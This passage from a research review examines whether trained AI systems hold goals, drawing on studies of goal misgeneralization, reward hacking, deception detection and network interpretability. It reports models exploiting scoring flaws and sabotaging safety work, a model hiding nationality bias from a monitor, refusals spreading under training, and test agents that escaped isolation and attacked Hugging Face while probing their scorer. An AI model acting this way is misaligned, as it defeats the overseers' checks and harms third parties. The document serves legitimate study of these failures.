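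Almost any long-term aim could give a model a reason to score well, so there are many more possible schemers than models that want exactly gold coins. Carlsmith doubts that this makes training likely to produce a schemer, because that inference assumes training picks at random from all the high-scoring models. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a diner who prefers Mexican food may still go to the Mexican one. He gives some weight to a looser version of the argument. His gut estimate is a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a model that performs well largely to gain power later, if the model has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

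A better prediction requires knowing which policies training tends to produce when several score equally well. It may tend to produce policies with simple goals, since these might take fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith thinks the difference would be tiny. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model. A capable model would also need most of these concepts to understand the world, whatever its goal. Schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, and he expects this disadvantage to outweigh any benefit from a simpler goal.

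The starting point may matter more. Training changes weights in small steps, so it can more easily reach a goal close to the one the model already has. A model that pursues gold objects needs only a small adjustment to pursue coins, whereas turning it into a schemer might require new mechanisms for long-term planning. The order of training could also matter, because later stages may leave a goal from an early stage in place if it scores well enough.

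Carlsmith assumes throughout that the model has goals and makes plans. A collection of habits with no shared goal could earn the same score, so his list of candidates is incomplete for anyone who hasn't yet accepted an intentional explanation.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while appearing to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

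The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had brought the same reward in training as going to the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so researchers need a baseline to interpret how often an agent gets the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

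"The agent wants to reach the wall" would also explain the original result. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each situation. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just left of the wall. The same rewards had taught the policy to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

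The team attributes such results partly to what is easiest to learn. A substitute goal may use simpler features than the intended one, or give the agent more frequent signs of progress. Reward can still determine which goal an agent learns if training includes situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. When the team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere in the level.

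More variation doesn't always work so quickly. In another game, agents learned to find cheese placed in the upper right corner of a maze. The team then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Looking for the cheese itself already earned slightly more reward before then, so a small advantage for the intended goal doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

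Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to decide when an agent's behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were trying to reach some destination, averaging over many possible destinations. They then compare this with the path's probability under a range of policies that have no goal. In a small grid, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a path that got stuck when the starting point changed.

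Under this test, whether a policy has a goal depends on which description best fits its behaviour, which suits a dispositional view. The test is hard to use outside small environments because someone has to list the possible goals and calculate the probabilities. People could also still disagree about CoinRun, since a habit of moving right combined with a skill for jumping obstacles would look much like a goal of getting as far right as possible.

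### Alice and Bob

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, two policies before reinforcement learning began. They used easy multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The label did not affect the question or its correct answer.

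The team wrote responses for two characters, Alice and Bob, who each give their name. Alice correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. From 375 questions, the team produced 1,500 transcripts, one for each combination of question, character and label. After being trained to imitate these transcripts, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time under either label.

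The team then trained the model by reinforcement on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, accuracy on new questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always answered as Alice. When the team instead trained it on label B, it came to answer mostly as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

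Larger models and models from other companies showed the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy under the trained label | Accuracy under the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

In the main experiment, Alice's share roughly doubled, so accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but the reported figure doesn't match. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their evaluation method, which always took the model's most probable next word and so exaggerated small imbalances between Alice and Bob. When they sampled words according to their probabilities in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

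The model could still answer the questions, since it answered them under label A. It wrote a name before each answer, and under label A only responses as Alice led to correct answers, so training made the model more likely to write "Alice". It also became more likely to write "Alice" under label B, where it had learned that Alice refuses. The refusals spread much as a harmful gene spreads when it is inherited together with a useful one.

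Reward under label A doesn't fully explain this. A model that answered as Alice under label A and as Bob under label B would have earned just as much reward in training and kept its accuracy everywhere. But after the earlier imitation stage, the model's choice of name under one label affected its choice under the other. Someone who knew only which answers had earned reward couldn't have predicted the refusals.

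### Why a head start matters

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the component policies stay fixed and training changes only how often each one appears. Let wᵢ be the share of policy i, rᵢ its average reward in training, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Training changes the score that determines wᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

This is the softmax policy gradient again, with whole policies in place of single actions. The team proved that every policy that gets less reward than the best one eventually loses all its share, which they call concentration. They also proved that if two policies both get the highest reward but one starts with a larger share, the ratio of its share to the other's keeps growing as long as training continues. They call this amplification.

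The factor wᵢ, which slows the spread of rare actions, also amplifies differences in starting shares. Suppose two policies that earn the same reward start with shares of 20% and 10%, and a third policy that earns nothing has the other 70%. By the time the third policy has fallen to 1%, the other two have about 92.5% and 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would have stayed at 2:1.

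In this model, training can turn a small initial difference in frequency between two equally rewarded policies into a large one. If the policies pursued different goals, the developers would mostly get the goal that was more common at the start.

In a similar experiment, the team replaced the labels with years and taught a model three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They then trained it on questions from 2025. Both the 2025 and 2026 policies would succeed on these, but the imitation data contained three times as many transcripts of the 2025 policy. After this training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. When the team next trained it on questions from 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

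When Barzdukas and colleagues designed the experiment, they had in mind a model that plans to cooperate during training and misbehave afterwards. Their construction doesn't require the model to plan or intend anything, though someone who saw only the refusals might suspect such a plan. A model can therefore improve wherever developers train it and keep failing elsewhere without a hidden goal, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of one.

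### How artificial the construction is

Explicit labels and names make the choice between policies unusually easy to observe, and perhaps to change through training. To address this, the team varied the design. In one version, the two kinds of question came from different tests, one of science and one of reading comprehension, with no added labels. Reinforcement learning on the reading comprehension questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from 36.5% to zero.

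Another version dropped the names and distinguished the policies by the language of their reasoning. The model learned to answer label A questions correctly when it reasoned in English and label B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese, and to refuse otherwise. It then underwent reinforcement learning on label B, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The proportion of Chinese reasoning under label A rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy under label A fell from 55% to 11%.

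These variations show that the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase, but not how common it is in ordinary training, where nobody writes transcripts that tie a skill under one condition to a refusal under another. Pretraining may leave a model with a mixture of characters, but researchers don't have a list of them or know which habits belong together. Training might also change the characters instead of only choosing among them. The team found it difficult to make all its variations at once, and doesn't claim that ordinary failures have the same internal cause.

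### The same exploit under different instructions

A study from Anthropic comes closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to use the hacks. It also behaved badly in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage work on AI safety.

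The team then trained models with a prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable. These models also learned to exploit the scoring, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread to other settings. The wider effect of rewarding the same action therefore depended on how the prompt described it.

A likely explanation is that the prompt changes which existing habits lead to the exploit. If the user permits the exploit, a model can use it while following instructions, so the reward strengthens a habit that is harmless elsewhere. If the user evidently wants a working program, the exploit goes against the user's wishes, and the reward may strengthen a general willingness to act against them. The model's pretraining data includes many examples of people who cheat in one matter and behave badly in others, which could be why cheating and other bad behavior are connected in the model.

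This experiment doesn't strictly compare identical training histories, because the prompt is part of the situation in which the model acts. But it shows that a record of which programs earned reward wouldn't be enough to predict the model's later behaviour. Unlike Barzdukas and colleagues, the Anthropic team didn't write the later failures into the training data. The team did, however, supply knowledge of the exploits and choose environments where the exploits worked, so we can't infer from the result how often such training happens by accident.

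The findings also fit more than one explanation of the bad behaviour. The model might have acquired a lasting aim that conflicts with its users' wishes, or it might have become more likely to respond as a dishonest character would. Either change would lead it to behave badly in several unrelated tests. The two might lead to different behaviour when pursuing the aim required honesty, because a dishonest character would have no particular reason to be honest.

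### Predicting behaviour from the whole training history

If reward alone is not enough, a fuller description of training might do better. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with agents that moved through small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second object. The researchers put each of the first 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

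The agents' choices between objects were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This supports describing the agents as having preferences, at least in the sense of a consistent ranking that predicts behaviour.

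The agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams trained networks from images with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. A general rule that shapes are simpler for networks than colours, or the reverse, would therefore have failed in one case, and researchers may have to measure this tendency separately for each kind of network and task.

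Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Suppose training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape equally until they add up to 4. An agent that trains on red crosses then values red and crosses at 2 each. When it moves on to black crosses, their shape already gives them a value of 2, so training adds only 1 to black and 1 to crosses. The agent ends with red at 2, black at 1 and crosses at 3.

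If the stages are run in the opposite order, black ends at 2 and red at 1. Both agents trained on the same two objects for the same reward. But in a maze with a red ring and a black ring, the first would choose red about 73% of the times it reached a ring, and the second would choose black just as often.

The full model also estimates how readily the agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version using only the last stage did worse. A version using both stages but leaving out their order did almost as well as the full model, so order had an effect but explained little of the overall variation. The agents were small, each had only one random seed, and the objects differed in ways the researchers had chosen and could list.

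Within those limits, a selection explanation can predict behaviour outside training, provided it covers the reward, the earlier stages of training, and what the network tends to learn from those stages. An intentional explanation can also predict such behaviour well, since the maze agents had consistent preferences. But Brown and Young identified those preferences by testing agents in mazes that training had not covered, or by using a model fitted to such tests. For a language model, researchers would also need to know which habits pretraining had connected and which of them the prompt had activated. Without that information, knowing that a model earned reward for an action is little help in predicting what it would pursue when the action no longer earned reward.

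## Tests of behaviour: whether beliefs and goals predict what models do

Two models with the same reward history can pursue different goals, so researchers who want to know what a model believes or wants have to test the model itself. They can do this without looking inside it by treating Dennett's intentional stance as a testable hypothesis. They infer a belief or goal from some of the model's behaviour, use it to predict behaviour they haven't yet seen, and check whether a rival account predicts that behaviour better.

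### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used three kinds of case, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, or whether one condition of a social science experiment produced a higher average than the other.

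Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. In one version, the model was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, it was told that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, it was offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that puts the probability at 25% should say yes to all three. The bet is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points on average. If the gain were 2 points, the bet would be worth −0.25 and the model should decline.

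Smolin and Wilder assumed that one degree of belief, z, lay behind all the answers to a case, and that

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z)).

Here P is the probability of a yes, and α and β are constants fitted to each question, with β positive so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

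For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it may not be useful to describe early language models as having beliefs, but that it is useful for highly capable ones. Their weaker models include small, recent ones such as Google's Gemma 3 4B, so the difference depends more on capability than on age.

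More flexible formulas, with two hidden numbers instead of one or curves instead of straight lines, didn't detectably improve the predictions. The team also fitted the formula without a version of the decision and a kind of case, then predicted the answers to that version in that kind of case. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, many of which needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold.

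This is good evidence of belief on the dispositional view, but it covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. The questions also included instructions about what to value, so the study couldn't test for the models' own goals.

It also found that a model's belief depends partly on what it has just written. The team had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. In a typical case, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so training can't explain why a model rated a player a likely werewolf in one run but not in another.

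### How hard models try

To test for a goal, researchers have to separate trying from ability, because a model may fail at something it is doing its best to achieve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal given in the prompt. Their score is

(R − R₀)/(R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its score is 0.75.

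In one task, the model was given three, four or five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate R*, the team separately asked the model only to find the height of a block, then simulated how well it would choose if it measured as carefully in the full task. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

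Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Most of the eight models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below what its abilities allowed.

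Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model trained this way might measure a block only once out of habit, or it might be trading off the user's goal against a goal of its own, such as finishing early. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, so their results fit either explanation.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent with changes that should make no difference if it has a goal. The agent coped well when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal did affect it, so an observer who knew only its assigned goal would mispredict its behaviour wherever such cues appeared.

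### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that does the wrong thing may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or its behaviour may serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these cases apart by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the average error into bias, which measures how wrong the model's typical answer is, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ. They call variance's share of that error "error-incoherence".

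In the programming tasks, each attempt received a score of 1 or 0 on each test of the code. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, is p. A test the model always fails has an incoherence of 0, while one it fails in a tenth of its attempts has an incoherence of 0.9.

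The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the pattern isn't explained only by harder questions needing more reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

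Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a bad goal. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

Incoherence can rise even while a model becomes more consistent, because it measures the share of the model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the error from bias falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and the error from variance falls from 0.04 to 0.03. The total error falls from 0.20 to 0.04, but incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Capable models can therefore have the stable beliefs that Smolin and Wilder found and still make mostly random errors.

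Random behaviour can also serve a goal, as when a poker player bluffs at random on one weak hand in ten so that opponents can't tell when she is bluffing. But a model that always names the wrong capital of Australia may only have a fact wrong. The measure is therefore better evidence of how well observers can predict a failure than of whether a goal lies behind it.

The tasks in the study also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate the errors, because a more capable model would get better at what earns reward. The coding environments in which Anthropic's models learned to cheat are closer to that situation.

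### When the game may soon end

Games allow a sharper test, because a small change in the rules can reverse which move best serves a goal. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten fixed strategies. One was Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the match. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator nothing. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the chance that the match would end after each round.

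If p is the chance that the game ends after each round, always cooperating against Grim Trigger earns 3/p points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperating earns more when p is below one half. The table compares these totals, which ignore a cap of 30 rounds, with how often two of the models cooperated against all their opponents.

| Chance of ending | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
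|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros also recorded how each model responded to the previous round, which they call its strategic fingerprint. When the chance of ending was 10%, both models cooperated 99.2% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. After cooperating with a partner who defected, Gemini cooperated again 3.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 15.5%. These figures describe each model's strategy, not what it wants. GPT-4o mini kept the same habits when the chance of ending was 75%, but Gemini's changed greatly. Assuming that both models wanted points would have predicted Gemini's behaviour but not GPT-4o mini's.

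Gemini might still have been following a rule from its training text, such as "defect when the game is nearly over". Payne and Alloui-Cros doubt that memory explains much, because the opponents and the lengths of matches were unpredictable. Changing the payoffs could test this. If mutual cooperation earned 4.5 points instead of 3, and each round had a 75% chance of being the last, cooperating with Grim Trigger would earn 6 points on average and defecting would still earn 5.3. A model following the rule would keep defecting, while one that wanted points and expected its partner to retaliate would cooperate.

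The models wrote a short reason before each of nearly 32,000 moves. In a coded sample from the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini referred to how long the match might last in 146 of 148 reasons. It cooperated after only one of those 146, which mistakenly put the expected length at 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Cooperation would have made sense in a match of 4 rounds, so the mistaken belief and the goal of scoring points together explain the move. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat such mistakes as evidence that the reasons shape the moves, but only an experiment that altered the reasoning could confirm this. GPT-4o mini's reasons fit its assigned goal less well. In one, it noted the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds.

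Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave high-scoring players more copies and low-scoring ones fewer. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Nobody retrained the models between phases, so only their shares of the population changed. Selection therefore explains why defectors filled the final population, but not why Gemini defects. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may also have affected which players survived.

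### Deception with and without intent

The difference between a habit and a goal matters most when a model misleads people. Females of some firefly species imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that approach. Biologists can call this functional deception without supposing that the females intend to mislead.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The stick insect, which can't help looking like a twig, is at the bottom. An opossum that plays dead when threatened deceives by reflex. A dog may learn a similar reflex if whining at the door, as though it needed to relieve itself, has led to games in the garden. A poker player deceives strategically when she bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Selection or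 learning by reward can fully explain the first three cases, but the bluff also requires an intentional explanation.

We can find out which kind of deception a dog is practising by watching what it does when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. If it keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a habit.

Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. Nobody has settled whether the model planned to hide its reasons or training simply made it use harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the training was so narrow.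 Researchers could test this by telling the model that there was no monitor. A habit of harsh wording would continue, whereas a plan to conceal would no longer have a purpose.

This uncertainty makes it hard to test deception detectors, which flag when a model is strategically deceiving people. Developers can only check a detector against examples they know to be strategic deception or honesty. If their examples of deception are actually reflexes, the detector may do well on them and still miss a model that plans to mislead its testers.

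Role-play makes good examples of AI deception hard to find. AI assistants have usually been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. Suppose a prompt casts a model as a salesman for an unsafe heater, and the model tells a customer that the heater is safe. The model may be trying to mislead the customer, or it may be treating the conversation as fiction, with nobody to mislead. The prompt may even have changed what the model believes about the heater. Smith and colleagues show that prompts sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs. If they do, the model can contradict what it said elsewhere without lying.

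Smolin and Wilder's method offers some help. Within the same conversation, a researcher could ask the model to bet on whether the heater was safe. If it bet that the heater was dangerous, its sales talk probably didn't reflect its belief. But the model might place the bet as the salesman would, and the researcher would then have measured the character's belief rather than the model's. Smith and colleagues consider several other ways round the problem, including training models to deceive on purpose and collecting cases from ordinary use. They think these would help but would mostly run into the same difficulty in establishing what the model believes and wants.

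Summerfield and colleagues argue more broadly that research on scheming has the same faults as the ape-language studies: researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdote and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are testing. Work like Smolin and Wilder's partly answers this criticism, because the researchers state in advance what having a belief would imply and check those implications on new cases. But it concerns beliefs about patients and werewolves, and a covert goal would be harder to test for because the model might have a reason to hide it.

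Defenders of scheming research can also reply that an anecdote matters more when the behaviour is dangerous. One well-documented case of sabotage proves that a model can commit it, whereas a film of one ape signing doesn't prove that apes have language. And a model with access to real computers can do real damage even if it is only playing a villain. These replies justify taking the cases seriously as warnings, but a claim about motive still needs the kind of test that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

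### The motive for an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. The investigators did not think the agents were mainly trying to steal answers.

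The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Unintended faults had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Within hours of making contact, and days before the attack, agents had worked out how to produce the answers anyway, so they had little reason to steal them. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Some agents therefore warned newcomers not to look at the answers.

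As far as METR could tell, this belief was false, because OpenAI had not included the check and the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. That makes the belief unusually good evidence for an intentional explanation. The warnings make sense if the agents wanted to pass and were mistaken about what passing required, but they can't have been a response to how the scorer really worked.

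The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also inferred the motive after the event. A new trial could test it by truthfully telling agents with impossible tasks that the scorer checks only the final answer. If METR is right, most of them should submit the answer without investigating the scorer.

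A selection explanation would begin with the agents' earlier training. If that training rewarded passing scores, and agents sometimes got them by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, it would have made them more likely to persist and to probe scorers. They would then have done the same on evaluation tasks they couldn't solve honestly, even without being rewarded there. Such training could produce agents that want to pass, which would fit METR's account, or agents that only have a habit of probing scorers.

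Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. A simple version of this explanation doesn't easily account for that behaviour, because rewarding each agent for its own score wouldn't obviously favour it. Someone defending a selection explanation would have to find earlier training in which helping other agents raised the reward, or show that the habit came from human text.

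The investigators could not look for such training, because earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Investigators could answer the first question from training records, but to answer the second they would have to run the agents again under changed conditions.

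## Evidence from inside trained networks

METR's investigators inferred the motive for the attack on Hugging Face from what the agents did and wrote, but agents with only a habit of probing scorers could have done and written much the same things. To choose between such explanations, researchers can look for the goal inside the network. They have better access to a network than biologists have to an animal's brain, because they can record every number the network calculates and change any of them partway through.

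### What an inner goal would have to be

Suppose someone says that an agent turned left in order to reach a coin. If this describes the processes inside the agent, and isn't just a useful way to predict its behavior, some state of the network must represent reaching the coin. The network must use that state to choose between left and right, and altering the state must change the choice.

The change in behaviour also has to fit the new outcome. If a researcher alters the state so that it represents a coin on the right, the agent should turn right and go round any wall in the way. A state that made the agent turn right whatever lay there would be a movement command rather than a goal, even though altering it would also change behaviour.

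### Reading a state and changing it

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe can locate the coin on levels it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about where the coin is.

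The network may not use that information. Suppose one activation, *a*, records the coin's position, another, *b*, records the wall's, and the network steers by 0 × *a* + 1 × *b*. A probe on *a* would predict the coin's position perfectly, yet changing *a* would have no effect on the steering. And if the coin were always beside the wall in the probe's examples, a probe on *b* would also predict the coin's position, even though *b* records only the wall's.

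Researchers therefore also change activations directly and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They either replace some activations with those from a different run, which they call patching, or shift them in a chosen direction.

### A planner produced by reward

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one bad push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent had no built-in planner and no explicit model of its moves' effects. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves. The network's design helped, since it runs three rounds of computation before each move and arranges its activations in a grid that matches the board.

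The team guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both far better from the activations than from the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent dropped a short route that was blocked and formed a longer one that worked. When the team made it stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it did next.

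To test whether the agent acted on its plans, the team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. The team then shifted the activations for squares on the short route towards "never" and marked only the first step of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

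| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, with widely varying success, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the agent had to find the rest of the long route without help, and in the published examples its decoded plan also switched to that route. This suggests that "never" does more than repel the agent from certain squares.

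Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network from early in training and found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when probes could first detect its plans. Reward can therefore produce planning that nobody programmed. We can explain a particular move by citing the agent's plan, and selection explains why the agent plans at all.

The evidence for a goal is weaker than the evidence for planning, because the interventions changed the agent's route but not its destination. A stronger test would be to alter the agent's representation of where a target is and check whether the agent pushes a box to an empty square. The team found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

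### Rhyming without planning ahead

A model can produce a good result without planning it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It could plan, selecting "rabbit" early and choosing the words in between to lead up to it, or improvise, selecting a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The model is planning only if an early internal state represents the later word and influences the words that come before that word.

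In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) searched for early rhyme plans in 14 open models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, about eight words or word-pieces in advance. They then patched in activations from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new ending.

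| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

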